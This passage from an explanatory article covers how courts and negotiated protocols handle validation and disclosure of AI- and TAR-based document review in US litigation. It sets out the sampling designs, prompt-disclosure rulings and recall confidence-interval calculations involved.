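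The comparison with search terms doesn't clearly favor secrecy either. With keywords, the opponent usually sees the list and can propose additions. With an LLM, an opponent who sees neither the instructions nor the error rate knows less about the review than it would about a keyword search. The burden of disclosure may also be small. LinkedIn's people were already checking samples from each category. If those samples included documents that aiR had rejected, as the description suggests, LinkedIn had at least some of the information it needed to estimate elusion.

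Magistrate Judge Rukhsanah Singh of the federal court in New Jersey gave more weight to considerations like these in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation*, decided on April 11, 2025. The law firm Quinn Emanuel quotes her as writing that courts have required "some level of transparency and validation" because of the complexity of TAR and the duties under Rule 26(g).

eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a dispute over how Express Scripts, the producing party, would validate a review that used continuous active learning. The company had already agreed to validate the review and disclose certain metrics, but it wanted to leave documents that had gone through quality control out of the validation sample. Singh, concerned that this could make the recall figure "opaque and potentially unreliable," ordered sampling from the full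 set of documents subject to TAR, following an earlier protocol from the *Broiler Chicken* litigation. She also required the company to train on all reviewers' decisions for most of the review, and to warn the plaintiffs before limiting the training to documents that had passed quality control. If the plaintiffs objected and the parties could not agree, the company had to wait for a ruling. Grossman had given an expert opinion against "cherry-picking" the training examples.

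Singh refused the plaintiffs' request to fix a stopping point in advance. Express Scripts had agreed to hand over the responsive documents from its validation samples, but she thought it too early to make the company reveal which part of the collection each one came from. The plaintiffs could still expect to read those documents and to receive a recall estimate from a sample that covered the whole review. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* got neither. Much of the difference comes from what each producing party had agreed to disclose.

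### Two days apart in the same court

On July 2, 2026, one day after Beeler's order reached the docket, another magistrate judge in her district took a different approach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was suing Uber, which had produced about 18,000 documents from its custodians and said this was 25 percent of the total. The FTC calculated a total of 72,000 and called it "shockingly low." Uber replied that the 25 percent figure left out Slack messages and that the final count would be closer to 156,000.

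About 10 percent of the documents in Uber's review were marked responsive. Uber attributed this to broad search terms, while the FTC suspected that Uber's reviewers were reading its requests too narrowly. According to eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026), Judge Thomas Hixson wrote that there was "no real way to answer that question without data." He ordered Uber to produce a random sample of 300 non-privileged documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive in the initial seed set. If the sample showed that the reviewers had trained the software badly, he could order Uber to retrain it.

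Uber argued that the documents were work product, a lawyer's protected preparation for a case, because they would reveal what its lawyers considered responsive. Hixson answered that the responsive documents would reveal the same thing, so by Uber's reasoning no party would ever have to produce anything. He also noted that a 2017 ruling Uber had cited, *Winfield v. City of New York*, ordered a sample of 300 documents too.

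A sample that small is enough to answer the FTC's question. Suppose the reviewers coded 1,000 seed documents and marked 100 responsive, when a fair reading of the requests would have given 200. Then 100 of the 900 rejected documents were wrongly rejected, and a random sample of 300 of the 900 should contain about 33 of them, which would be hard to miss. If the reviewers had overlooked only five responsive documents, the sample would contain one or two. The sample tests only the reviewers' coding of the seed set, so it does not show how many responsive documents the trained software ranked too low in the rest of the collection.

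The evidence of a deficiency makes it hard to explain why the two orders differ, because both requesting parties relied mainly on document counts. The FTC had a somewhat better case because it had a production to examine and a responsiveness rate that the two sides explained differently, while the *Schulte* plaintiffs had only the size of the population. The protocol in *Schulte* also specified what LinkedIn had to disclose, and Beeler required only those disclosures. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep reaching different conclusions where no protocol settles the matter. These two rulings give a requesting party good reason to ask for validation results when it negotiates the protocol, rather than wait until it suspects a problem.

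### Whether the instructions are protected

Neither order decided whether a producing party must reveal its prompts, the written instructions that tell an LLM what to look for. Berman and colleagues note that review protocols written for human reviewers are generally work product, but that courts may or may not extend that protection to prompts. They advise lawyers to label prompts as work product. The parties in another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, avoided the question by agreeing to exchange their prompts and elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

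In November 2026, Judge Vernon Oliver, a federal judge in Connecticut, upheld an order to disclose the AI prompts that an expert witness or her team had used in producing her report. The ruling did not concern prompts used for a production. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find documents that could be relevant to a question. A research assistant had run the review with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that the judge added a ground for disclosure: prompts that determine which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, and Rule 26 requires her report to disclose that basis.

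The rule on expert reports does not apply to a company reviewing its own files, because the company offers no expert opinion. But Oliver's reasoning weakens the argument that a prompt is only a private note between a lawyer and a machine. The foundation told Shell in August 2025 that it had not stored the experimental prompts. It has until December 18, 2026, to comply.

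## Writing a validation protocol both sides can accept

The plaintiffs in *Schulte* lost partly because their ESI protocol required so little. According to Minerva26, the two sides had negotiated it in 2023 and never tried to amend it. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) concludes that a party that wants figures on the other side's AI review should consider writing specific disclosure terms into the protocol.

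Those terms make up a validation protocol, which sets out how the producing party will test its review and how much of the test the opposing party will see. Three texts show the range of possible terms.

*Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (Gilbert, 2018) set rules for everyone in the *Broiler Chicken* antitrust litigation. Gilbert was the magistrate judge, and Maura Grossman, Cormack's co-author, was the special master, an outside expert appointed to handle part of a case. Judge Singh later borrowed from this protocol in the insulin litigation.

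*Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (Hedin, 2023) is a template that parties can adapt. Bruce Hedin, who co-wrote the official report on the 2009 TREC Legal Track, drafted it for IEEE, an engineering association, and The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. He acknowledges drawing on the *Broiler Chicken* protocol.

The third text comes from *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which authors accuse an AI chip company of training its own language models on pirated books. The two sides agreed on a protocol with separate rules for AI review, and Magistrate Judge Robert Illman of the Northern District of California approved it. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* dates the order July 7, 2026. Judge Beeler had already signed the *Schulte* order on June 30, so she was not rejecting an example that a colleague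 had just set. Minerva26 instead places the *Cerebras* order a week before *Schulte*.

| | *Broiler Chicken* (2018) | IEEE and Future Society model (2023) | *Cerebras* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it came about | Court order | Template | Agreement approved by a judge |
| Losses from search terms | Outside the recall test | Separate test | Separate sampling of excluded documents |
| Sample | 500 marked responsive, 500 rejected by people, 2,000 excluded by software | 400 marked responsive, 3,400 set aside | About 2,400 documents that the AI rejected |
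| Who codes it | A lawyer who knows the case, blind | Lawyers who know the case, blind | People whose names and qualifications the other side receives |
| Disclosed about the method | Software, vendor, training method, quality checks | Type of process, its track record, people responsible | Model version, all prompts and revisions, scoring thresholds |
| Disclosed about the result | Coding of all 3,000 documents, missed documents, recall | Six counts, responsive documents from the sample | Prevalence, recall, precision, elusion |
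| Result that suffices | No fixed figure; 70–80% recall is consistent with an adequate review | 75% recall, and no missed document both important and unique | Elusion of 3% or less |
| After a bad result | More review and another validation | Repair, then a partial or full retest | Negotiation and corrective measures |
| Unresolved disputes | Special master, then judge | Judge | Judge |

### What counts as the collection

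The *Broiler Chicken* protocol defines the collection as the documents left after search terms and other filters, and assumes the parties have already established that it is adequate. That keeps the test simple, but it also means a responsive document that contained none of the search terms can't count as a miss.

Gilbert left the parties to negotiate the search terms. The producing party proposed a list, the requesting party had 12 days to suggest changes, and the producing party then had eight days to support any objections, which it could do with estimates of how many relevant and irrelevant documents a disputed term would add. The requesting party could propose more terms once, 60 days after a deadline for early productions, by which time it would have documents to learn from. It could also ask for a few custodians' email to go to the ranking software without first being filtered by keyword.

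Hedin's model tests the cull itself. Lawyers code a random sample of 400 documents that the search terms kept and another of 6,000 that the terms excluded. The cull passes if the estimated number of responsive documents it excluded is at most 10 percent of the number of responsive documents it kept, and if no responsive document in the excluded sample is both important and unique. A cull that barely passes keeps about 91 percent of the responsive documents. If the review then finds 75 percent of those, end-to-end recall is about 68 percent.

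Coding those 6,400 documents would take roughly 160 to 210 hours at the pace of the human team in the Redgrave comparison. Hedin advises a party to skip the cull if it would spend more on the test than the cull would save.

A court can also require one measure that covers every stage. In the federal litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the two sides submitted competing protocols, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California chose between them clause by clause in *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024). Uber wanted no section on end-to-end validation. The court adopted the plaintiffs' version, which directs the parties to agree on sampling that will show an "appropriate level of end-to-end recall," but did not set a figure for that recall. It reasoned that because Uber must certify its production under Rule 26(g), it was appropriate for Uber to show the plaintiffs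 that it had made a reasonable inquiry.

End-to-end recall is the most useful of these measures for a requesting party because it reflects responsive documents lost at any stage after collection. But it takes more work to estimate, because the sample has to include documents that the search terms excluded, and responsive ones may be very rare among them.

The *Cerebras* parties addressed the same problem in their terms on "layering," which means applying two methods in succession to one set of documents. As Twigger explains in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a party must disclose its plan to layer before doing so, discuss it with the other side, and compare hit counts with and without layering. The opponent may then sample the excluded documents. The sample could provide the evidence against particular search terms that the *Schulte* plaintiffs lacked.

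### Which documents to sample, and how many

Gilbert's protocol divides the collection into documents marked responsive, documents a person read and rejected, and documents the software excluded from human review. It samples 500 documents from each of the first two groups and 2,000 from the third. Suppose two million documents remain after culling. The software excludes 1.8 million, and people read the other 200,000, marking half responsive and rejecting half. Each sampled document then represents 200 documents in the first two groups and 900 in the third. With an even split of 1,000 per group, each sampled document in the third group would represent 1,800, and a single coding decision there would move the estimate twice as far, which is a reason to sample that group most heavily.

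Sampling the documents already marked responsive helps show how much the review missed, because recall depends partly on how many responsive documents the review found, and some documents marked responsive will be mistakes. Without this sample, the producing party's recall estimate would count every irrelevant document it produced as responsive.

Hedin's model puts all the documents set aside into one group, whether a person or the software rejected them. In the example, each of the 3,400 sampled documents would stand for about 560, which gives a finer view of the software's misses than Gilbert's sample does, but only about 180 would be documents that a person had rejected, compared with Gilbert's 500. The figures the producing party must disclose under the model would not separate the software's errors from the reviewers' errors, which need different remedies. If the software ranked responsive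 documents too low, the party can read further down the ranking or retrain the software. If reviewers rejected them, as happened with most of the human team's misses in the Redgrave comparison, reading further would not recover them.

The two texts also treat email attachments differently. Hedin's model counts an attachment as found if its email was marked responsive, even if the reviewer judged the attachment itself irrelevant. Gilbert counts it only if the review found the attachment itself responsive. Hedin's rule reflects what the opponent will receive when emails and attachments are produced together, while Gilbert's is a stricter test of the review's decisions.

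A fixed sample size is easy to negotiate but suits some collections better than others. Hedin recommends sampling 2,230 of the discarded documents if at least 10 percent of the files under review are responsive, and 12,050 if less than 1 percent are. His default of 3,400 is for parties who don't know the percentage. When less than 1 percent are responsive, even a sample of 12,050 would give a recall estimate with a margin of error of more than ten percentage points in nearly half of the outcomes he calculated.

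The *Cerebras* protocol requires 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, rather than a fixed number of documents. By the usual formula, that takes a sample of about 2,400 documents from a large null set. Twigger calls the margin tight, since the five-point margin common in TAR would take only about 385. She also considers the *Cerebras* terms among the most demanding required for TAR. That may be true of the disclosures, but Gilbert had required a sample of 2,500 discarded documents eight years earlier.

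Gilbert's validation requirement also applies to a party that uses no software to rank documents. That party must sample 500 documents its reviewers marked responsive and 2,500 they rejected. Treating both methods equally avoids penalizing parties for choosing TAR, a concern Judge Peck raised in *Rio Tinto*. Research on human reviewers also supports equal treatment.

### Who codes the sample

Under the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, the 3,000 sampled documents are mixed together, with nothing to show which group a document came from or how anyone had coded it. The protocol calls for a lawyer who knows the case and the document requests to code the sample. That lawyer may have worked on the original review. Hedin's model has nearly the same rule, and the producing party chooses the coders.

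The test is blind only if the sample mixes accepted and discarded documents. If a lawyer received only discarded documents, hiding the earlier decisions would be pointless, because the review would have rejected every document. A lawyer who hopes the review is finished might then resolve doubtful cases in its favor. A sample drawn only from the null set, like the 2,400 documents in *Cerebras*, has this weakness unless the party mixes in documents that the AI accepted. The *Cerebras* parties will need some accepted documents anyway, because they also have to report recall and precision.

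Blind coding can't correct for a narrow reading of the requests. Suppose 2,000 documents are responsive on a fair reading, but the producing party's lawyers read the requests narrowly and recognize only 1,000. Their review finds 800 of those and marks 100 of the other 1,000. If a colleague with the same narrow view codes the sample, measured recall will be about 80 percent, although on the fair reading it is 45 percent (900 of 2,000). The opponent would not see the problem in the documents handed over under Gilbert's or Hedin's terms, because those include only documents that the producing party's coder marked responsive.

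*Pretrial Order No. 9* goes further by letting the plaintiffs' chosen reviewers code every non-privileged document in Uber's validation sample, also without knowing how Uber coded it. They log disagreements, the parties try to resolve them, and the court decides the rest. The reviewers may look at documents Uber marked non-responsive only to raise and settle these disagreements. Uber objected that this gave the plaintiffs too much access to and influence over its search, but the court regarded the arrangement as a form of quality control consistent with Rule 26(g).

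Uber later obtained a similar right in the same litigation. *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* (Favro, 2026) describes an order of June 2, 2025 that required certain plaintiffs to produce information about their social media accounts and posts. The plaintiffs' lawyers would judge what was responsive, but Uber could review samples of the plaintiffs' activity, learn which items the lawyers had marked responsive and contest their decisions. The court acknowledged that producing parties traditionally make these decisions themselves, but it departed from that practice because the responsiveness of social media "may sometimes be a subjective question."

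Letting the opponent code the sample is the best safeguard against a self-serving reading of the requests, but it is also the most intrusive term in any of these protocols, because the opponent sees irrelevant files. A company's irrelevant files may be dull or commercially sensitive. In the 2025 order, the irrelevant files were the personal posts of people suing over sexual assault. The argument for such access is strongest when the sides seriously disagree about what a request covers, as the FTC and Uber did in their separate dispute in 2026.

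A party could also draw several samples and report the best one. If the margin of error is ten points, a review with a true recall of 70 percent has about a one-in-six chance of scoring above 75 on one sample. A party that drew five samples would probably get at least one score above 75. Hedin suggests that a suspicious opponent require a list of the sampled documents' ID numbers before anyone reads them, which fixes the sample in advance. He leaves this requirement out of the standard text because he assumes that most lawyers behave ethically. But the list takes little effort to produce and reveals no content, so there is a good argument for always requiring it.

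### What the other side sees

In *Broiler Chicken*, a party that wanted to use TAR first had to disclose the software and vendor, how it would train the software, which sources it would leave out and what quality checks it planned. The opponent then had seven days to raise concerns. It could also suggest training examples, which the producing party could reject unless the special master or the court ruled otherwise. After validation, the opponent received a table showing how the expert had coded each of the 3,000 sampled documents and which group each came from. It also received the recall estimate and a copy of every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the review had missed.

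Those copies are probably the most valuable item on the list, because they show what kind of document the review missed. The opponent was already entitled to these documents, so the producing party gives up nothing it had a right to keep.

Under Hedin's approach, the producing party discloses its results but chooses its own method and does not have to reveal its training documents. The opponent may offer up to 500 examples. The producing party may ignore them but has to disclose whether it used them. Afterward it provides six numbers: the sizes of the responsive and discarded groups, the sizes of the two samples, and the number of responsive documents found in each sample. The opponent can use these to calculate recall and its margin of error.

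The model protocol calls for these disclosures if the producing party "believes that the validation exercise provides evidence" of an effective review. Read literally, that condition would let a party whose review failed disclose nothing to its opponent until a later test succeeded. A requesting party adapting the protocol should make the disclosures unconditional.

In *Cerebras* the emphasis is on method. A party using AI to decide responsiveness has to disclose:

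- the identity and version of each model, and where it runs;
- how the party selected the documents for the AI, including any earlier culling;
- all prompts, templates and settings, with any later change marked up and sent within three business days;
- how the system scores documents, and how many fell into each category;
- how often the party adjusted the model or the prompts, and what difference this made.

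Lawyers must confirm the AI's decisions on privilege and check for invented content. A party can withhold a proprietary prompt, but it must log the prompt and let the opponent's lawyers inspect it in confidence.

Seeing the prompts early lets the opponent object to a misreading before the software applies it to hundreds of thousands of documents. If an instruction limits "training data" to finished datasets, for example, the authors' lawyers could point out that their request also covered discarded drafts. Correcting the instruction then is easier than correcting it after a failed validation. Reading the prompts does not replace checking a sample of the documents.

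There are also practical objections. Lawyers may revise a prompt many times, and each change after the initial disclosure starts another three-day period. Twigger wonders whether a party must report every routine update to a model that changes often. She adds that decisions about how to select documents have typically been privileged. eDiscovery Today expressed surprise that the parties had not treated the prompts as work product.

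### What result is good enough

Under Gilbert's order, recall of 70 to 80 percent, measured on a sample that a knowledgeable lawyer codes blind, is "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review. A review can pass with lower recall or fail with higher recall, because the decision also depends on how many documents it missed and whether they are new and important or marginal and duplicative.

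The Uber passengers' lawyers proposed a stricter rule, which would require the parties to discuss a remedy if recall fell below 80 percent or if "novel or significant" documents turned up in the null set. Uber replied that no conceivable TAR method was likely to meet the plaintiffs' benchmarks. The court kept the 80 percent trigger but added language much like Gilbert's, so that even a result below 70 percent would not by itself make the review inadequate.

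Hedin prefers a default of 75 percent recall for parties who have no reason to choose another number. He argues first that a competent team can reach it. Seven of the 53 entries in the TREC interactive task between 2008 and 2010 did so. In the 2015 Total Recall Track, participants' best results reached 75 percent average recall with at least 50 percent precision in 21 of 34 cases. The 2008–2010 figures only weakly support calling 75 percent a reasonable expectation, since most entries fell short. The 2015 results are more encouraging, but they measured what systems selected, with no reviewer afterward who might reject a responsive document by mistake.

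Hedin also argues that business files repeat information. The same fact often appears in several emails, a draft and a presentation, so a review that finds three-quarters of the documents will usually find more than three-quarters of the facts. He accepts that this can fail if the missing quarter is concentrated in one topic. His model therefore requires someone to read every responsive document in the sample of discarded documents and ask whether it might help decide an issue in the case and whether it contains information missing from the documents already found. If even one passes both tests, the review may need more work.

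This rule is reasonably demanding, because in the earlier example one sampled document stood for about 560 others. The producing party judges importance first, but the opponent receives the same documents and can disagree. Uniqueness is harder to judge because it requires knowing what else is in a huge production.

The numerical trigger in *Cerebras* is elusion, which the order says "shall not exceed 3%," according to Exterro's *When AI and Hyperlinks Meet Discovery*. As Twigger describes the terms, the parties must confer and take corrective measures if the rate is higher, so exceeding the limit doesn't automatically invalidate the review. Elusion is easy to measure because it needs only a sample of the discarded documents. But low elusion can hide poor recall, so the recall figure that the protocol also requires deserves more attention.

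### What follows a bad result, and who decides

Under Gilbert's order, the parties met after the requesting side had examined the validation results. If the discarded set still contained a substantial number of responsive documents that were neither marginal nor duplicative, the parties had to continue the review and repeat validation as warranted. If they disagreed about whether the review had to continue, Grossman would decide, and either side could ask the court to review her ruling.

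A special master who understands sampling can settle such a dispute faster than a judge who would first need competing experts to explain it. But the parties may have to pay the special master, and specialists in a small field have their own views and clients. Grossman had helped develop continuous active learning before she oversaw its use in *Broiler Chicken*. In the passenger litigation she was Uber's expert, and she argued successfully that Uber's continuous method did not need the jointly coded training set the plaintiffs had proposed.

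Hedin matches the retest to the problem. If the misses are confined to one kind of document, such as spreadsheets from a single department, the producing party can search for those and run a narrow test of the repair. If the misses are varied and spread throughout the files, it has to repair the review and repeat the full validation, for which it should draw a new sample. The producing party still chooses the remedy.

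*Pretrial Order No. 9* names two possible remedies for Uber, which are to read further down the ranked list or to train another model on the responsive documents found in the null set. The second is useful when the original model has missed a whole category of responsive documents, because reviewers working down the same ranking may take a long time to reach them.

### Why parties agree to disclosures a court might not order

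The federal rules did not expressly require the *Cerebras* parties to exchange prompts or report elusion. Twigger, who has practiced for about 30 years, said that when she read the protocol, she thought she would never agree to any of it. She thinks the lawyers most likely expected a detailed agreement to cost less than fighting over each question by motion. Cerebras's law firm, Keker, Van Nest & Peters, is also OpenAI's lead trial counsel in the copyright cases over AI training. By Twigger's account, OpenAI lost most of its fights over disclosure in those cases.

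Judge Illman had ruled on a similar dispute in July 2024, in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. The parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion, and about sample size. The plaintiffs wanted 98 percent confidence and a two-point margin of error, which takes about 3,400 documents by the usual formula. OpenAI proposed 95 percent and five points, which takes about 385. Illman instead ordered the parties to disclose their search terms, validation methods and end-to-end recall. Two years later the *Cerebras* parties agreed on 95 percent confidence, as OpenAI had proposed, and a two-point margin, as the *Tremblay* plaintiffs had. Given the earlier ruling, Cerebras's lawyers could expect that refusing to share validation figures would probably lead to a motion before the same judge, which they had a fair chance of losing.

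A producing party can also get protections in return. In Hedin's model protocol, the parties agree that recall of 75 percent or more supports the conclusion that the review was reasonably complete, and that the court should find the same. An opponent who has signed that will find it harder to attack the review later merely because it missed some documents. The protocol also spares the producing party from disclosing training documents or irrelevant files, and provides that handing over a privileged document does not waive the privilege.

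The requesting party gains certainty while it has no evidence of a problem. The *Cerebras* authors will receive figures like those the *Schulte* plaintiffs were refused, without first having to show a deficiency. Waiting can hurt the requesting party even before a sympathetic judge. In the FTC's case against Uber, eDiscovery Today reports, Judge Hixson remarked that parties using TAR sometimes exchange training sets at the start and validation results at the end, and said "that kind of transparency does not exist" there. He gave the FTC its sample of training documents, but it was too late to raise the recall target.

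Agreeing to a protocol carries risks, because it becomes a court order once a judge approves it, and a party that misses a deadline for sending a revised prompt may face sanctions for breaching it. The work is also a greater burden for a small party. At the Redgrave team's pace, coding Gilbert's 3,000 documents would take a lawyer 75 to 100 hours, which is minor in an industry-wide antitrust case but may be disproportionate in a dispute over one employee's dismissal. Gilbert allowed a party to object that the sample was too large for its circumstances, and Hedin lets a party with a small collection reduce his default sample sizes.

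## Estimating recall from a sample

Whichever protocol the parties sign, the producing party must estimate recall from a few thousand coded documents. If it drew a separate sample from each group of documents, it multiplies the responsive share of each sample by the size of the group to estimate how many responsive documents the group contains. Recall is then the number of responsive documents found divided by the number found plus the number missed.

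Suppose one million documents remain after culling, and the party draws samples of the sizes Judge Gilbert set in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018).

| Group | Documents in group | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 500 | 450 (90%) | 90,000 |
| Rejected by people | 50,000 | 500 | 25 (5%) | 2,500 |
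| Never read | 850,000 | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 17,000 |

The review found about 90,000 responsive documents and missed about 19,500. Estimated recall is 90,000 out of 109,500, or 82 percent.

Each of the 40 responsive documents in the unread sample stands for 425 documents in the unread group. If the lawyer coding the sample had found 30 responsive documents instead, estimated recall would have been 86 percent. With 50, it would have been 79 percent. Another random sample from the same files could easily have produced either count, so the estimate needs a range around it.

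### Putting an interval around the estimate

The usual range is a 95 percent confidence interval. If the party drew many samples and calculated an interval from each in the same way, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true recall, though any single interval either contains it or does not.

*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) sets out the standard calculation. It starts with the standard error of each sampled share, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. For a share p in a sample of n documents, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the unread group, it is √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. Across the group's 850,000 documents, that is about 2,660 documents.

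The next step is to work out how much an error of that size would change recall. Much of an error in the number found cancels out because that number is in both the numerator and the denominator, while the number missed is only in the denominator.

| Group | Standard error, in documents | Effect on recall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 1,340 | 0.2 |
| Rejected by people | 490 | 0.4 |
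| Never read | 2,660 | 2.0 |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is 2.04 points. Multiplying by 1.96, the standard figure for 95 percent confidence, gives a margin of 4 points. Estimated recall is 82 percent, with an interval from 78 to 86.

The unread group accounts for about 96 percent of the variance (the square of the combined standard error). If the lawyer read all 150,000 documents in the other two groups, the margin would shrink only from 4.0 to 3.9 points. Reading another 2,000 documents from the unread group would cut it to 2.9.

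That is a good reason to draw most of the sample from the unread group. Webber found that drawing about 80 percent of a sample from the documents a search did not retrieve gave close to the narrowest interval in a range of conditions, though it made the estimate of precision less exact. Gilbert's design draws 83 percent of the sample from the two groups the review set aside.

### What "plus or minus 5 percent" means

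Lawyers usually ask for a sample with "95 percent confidence and a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percent," or plus or minus 2, as the parties in *Tremblay* and *Cerebras* did. In practice these phrases only set the number of documents to sample. The usual formula for the sample size is 1.96² × p(1 − p) divided by the square of the margin, where p is the proportion being estimated. Since nobody knows p in advance, calculators assume 50 percent, the value that requires the largest sample. This gives the familiar 385 documents for a 5-point margin and 2,400 for a 2-point margin.

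The margin applies to a share of everything the party sampled from, such as the percentage of the whole collection that is responsive. Recall is a share of the responsive documents alone, so the irrelevant documents in the sample don't make the estimate more precise. In the worked example, about 11 percent of the collection is responsive. A random sample of 385 documents would contain about 42 responsive ones, enough to estimate recall to within 12 points. A sample of 2,400 would contain about 263, for a margin of nearly 5 points, more than twice the stated margin. Ahmadia and colleagues call it a common misconception that the stated margin applies to recall, and explain that the 385 has to be the number of responsive documents in the sample.

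Grossman and Cormack illustrate the mistake with a poll in which about 2 percent of Canadians, or 760,000 people, believe that the earth is flat. A survey of 2,400 people has a margin of error of 2 percent of all Canadians, also 760,000 people, so the margin is as large as the group being estimated. They calculate that estimating the number of believers to within 2 percent of that number would take a sample of 518,000 people. That figure seems to be missing a zero, because the formula they describe gives about 5.2 million. Replacing the formula's worst-case assumption that 50 percent are believers with the actual 2 percent reduces the sample to about 465,000, which is still impractically large.

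### How low prevalence inflates the sample

The rarer responsive documents are, the more irrelevant ones a lawyer has to read to find enough of them. The table shows the effect for simple random samples of a whole collection when true recall is 80 percent.

| Prevalence | Responsive documents in a sample of 2,400 | Margin on recall from that sample | Sample needed for a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
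| 25% | 600 | ±3 points | 980 |
| 10% | 240 | ±5 points | 2,460 |
| 5% | 120 | ±7 points | 4,920 |
| 2% | 48 | ±11 points | 12,300 |
| 1% | 24 | ±16 points | 24,600 |
| 0.5% | 12 | ±23 points | 49,200 |

At 1 percent prevalence, one lawyer working at the Redgrave team's pace would need roughly 600 to 800 hours to code enough documents for a 5-point margin. If recall were closer to 50 percent, the samples in the last column would have to be more than 1.5 times as large.

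Even when each group is sampled separately, the estimate of recall is imprecise if responsive documents are rare. Suppose the million documents in the worked example contained about a tenth as much responsive material. The review marks 10,000 documents as responsive, people reject 5,000, and 985,000 go unread. The samples from the first two groups again contain 450 and 25 responsive documents, so the review found about 9,000 and people wrongly rejected about 250. In the sample of 2,000 unread documents, the lawyer finds four that are responsive, each standing for almost 500. Estimated recall is 80 percent, close to the earlier figure, but the interval now runs from about 65 to 91 percent, more than three times as wide as before, although the lawyer coded 3,000 documents both times.

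A single coding decision also matters much more. If the lawyer had judged one of those four documents non-responsive, the estimate would have risen to 84 percent. One more responsive document would have lowered it to 77 percent. Experienced reviewers often disagree about individual documents, and this kind of confidence interval doesn't account for that disagreement.

How precisely a sample can estimate recall depends partly on how many responsive documents the review has already found. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, by a practitioner at a discovery vendor, compares two reviews that each leave 100,000 documents unread. In both, a sample of 383 unread documents contains five responsive ones, so each review has probably missed between 400 and 3,000. That puts recall between 91 and 99 percent for the review that has found 30,000 responsive documents,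 and between 57 and 91 percent for the one that has found 4,000.

Grossman and Cormack's model protocol has the same limitation. It calls for a sample of 400 documents marked responsive, 400 that people rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. They expected that an effective review might leave no responsive documents among those 1,600, which would show with 95 percent confidence that at most 0.23 percent of the excluded group was responsive. In a group of 850,000, that still allows for nearly 2,000 missed documents. That many misses would barely lower recall if the party had found 90,000 responsive documents, but if it had found only 4,000, recall could be as low as 67 percent.

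A cleverer sampling method can't avoid this burden. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves two results about any search that selects some items and excludes the rest. The first is that coding any number of selected items can't establish a useful limit on what the search missed. A party therefore can't demonstrate good recall by showing that its production is accurate.

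Their second result is that, to show a search missed fewer than a given number of relevant items, an audit must examine a number of excluded items roughly proportional to the size of the excluded group divided by that limit. This holds even if the search missed nothing, and even if the auditors adapt their sampling as they go and also code every item the search selected. With 985,000 unread documents, ruling out 2,000 misses takes a random sample of about 1,500 with no responsive documents in it, and ruling out 200 takes about 15,000. A case with a tenth as many responsive documents allows only a tenth as many misses at the same recall, so it needs about ten times the sample.

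### Intervals that contain the true recall as often as they should

The standard formula worked well for the first example because the unread sample contained 40 responsive documents. It becomes unreliable when a sample contains only a few. If neither rejected group's sample contains any, the formula gives a recall of 100 percent with a margin of zero, as though the review had certainly found everything.

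Webber tested nine ways of calculating the interval by simulating reviews whose true recall he knew. In one set of simulations, modeled on the 2008 and 2009 TREC Legal Track, with large collections and few relevant documents, the standard formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true recall only 86 percent of the time on average, and much less often in some cases. Two common corrections, which add one or two imaginary documents to each count, changed the average to 90 and 83 percent.

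The method he recommends reached 95 percent. For each group, it uses the sample and a beta-binomial distribution to estimate how plausible each possible number of responsive documents is. A computer then draws a number for each group at random from that distribution and calculates recall, repeating this 40,000 times. Dropping the lowest and highest 2.5 percent of the results leaves the interval. In 2012 this took about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so a party has no practical reason to prefer the cruder formula. For the first worked example, both methods give 78 to 86 percent.

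The standard interval and Webber's differ a great deal for some of the 2009 TREC results. On the request about prepay transactions, the standard formula gives an upper limit of 107 percent for Waterloo's recall, which is impossible, while Webber's interval is 45 to 93 percent. On financial forecasts, where Waterloo's estimated recall was 86.5 percent, the standard interval is 83 to 90 percent and Webber's is much wider, at 62 to 88 percent.

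The recall estimate also tends to be too high when the sample contains few of the relevant documents that the search missed. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, for a true recall of 25 percent. The other 3,000 are scattered among 100,000 unretrieved documents. With 100 documents sampled from each group, the estimate is 31 percent on average. About one time in twenty, the sample of unretrieved documents contains nothing relevant, which makes the estimate 100 percent. Webber points out that a party judged on the estimate alone would have an incentive to draw a small sample, because a small sample is less likely to include a relevant document that the search missed.

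Webber's method achieves 95 percent confidence on average across many kinds of collection. A court might prefer a minimum recall figure that holds at the stated confidence for every collection, which Webber left to future work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari provide one by combining exact limits from separate samples of the selected and excluded items. A simple version for the first worked example divides the 5 percent risk of error equally among the three groups and takes the least favorable plausible count for each, which gives a recall of at least 76 percent. The producing party has to report a minimum about two points below the lower end of the ordinary interval, but that seems reasonable in exchange for the guarantee if the parties are likely to argue over whether the review passed.

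### Different ways to draw the sample

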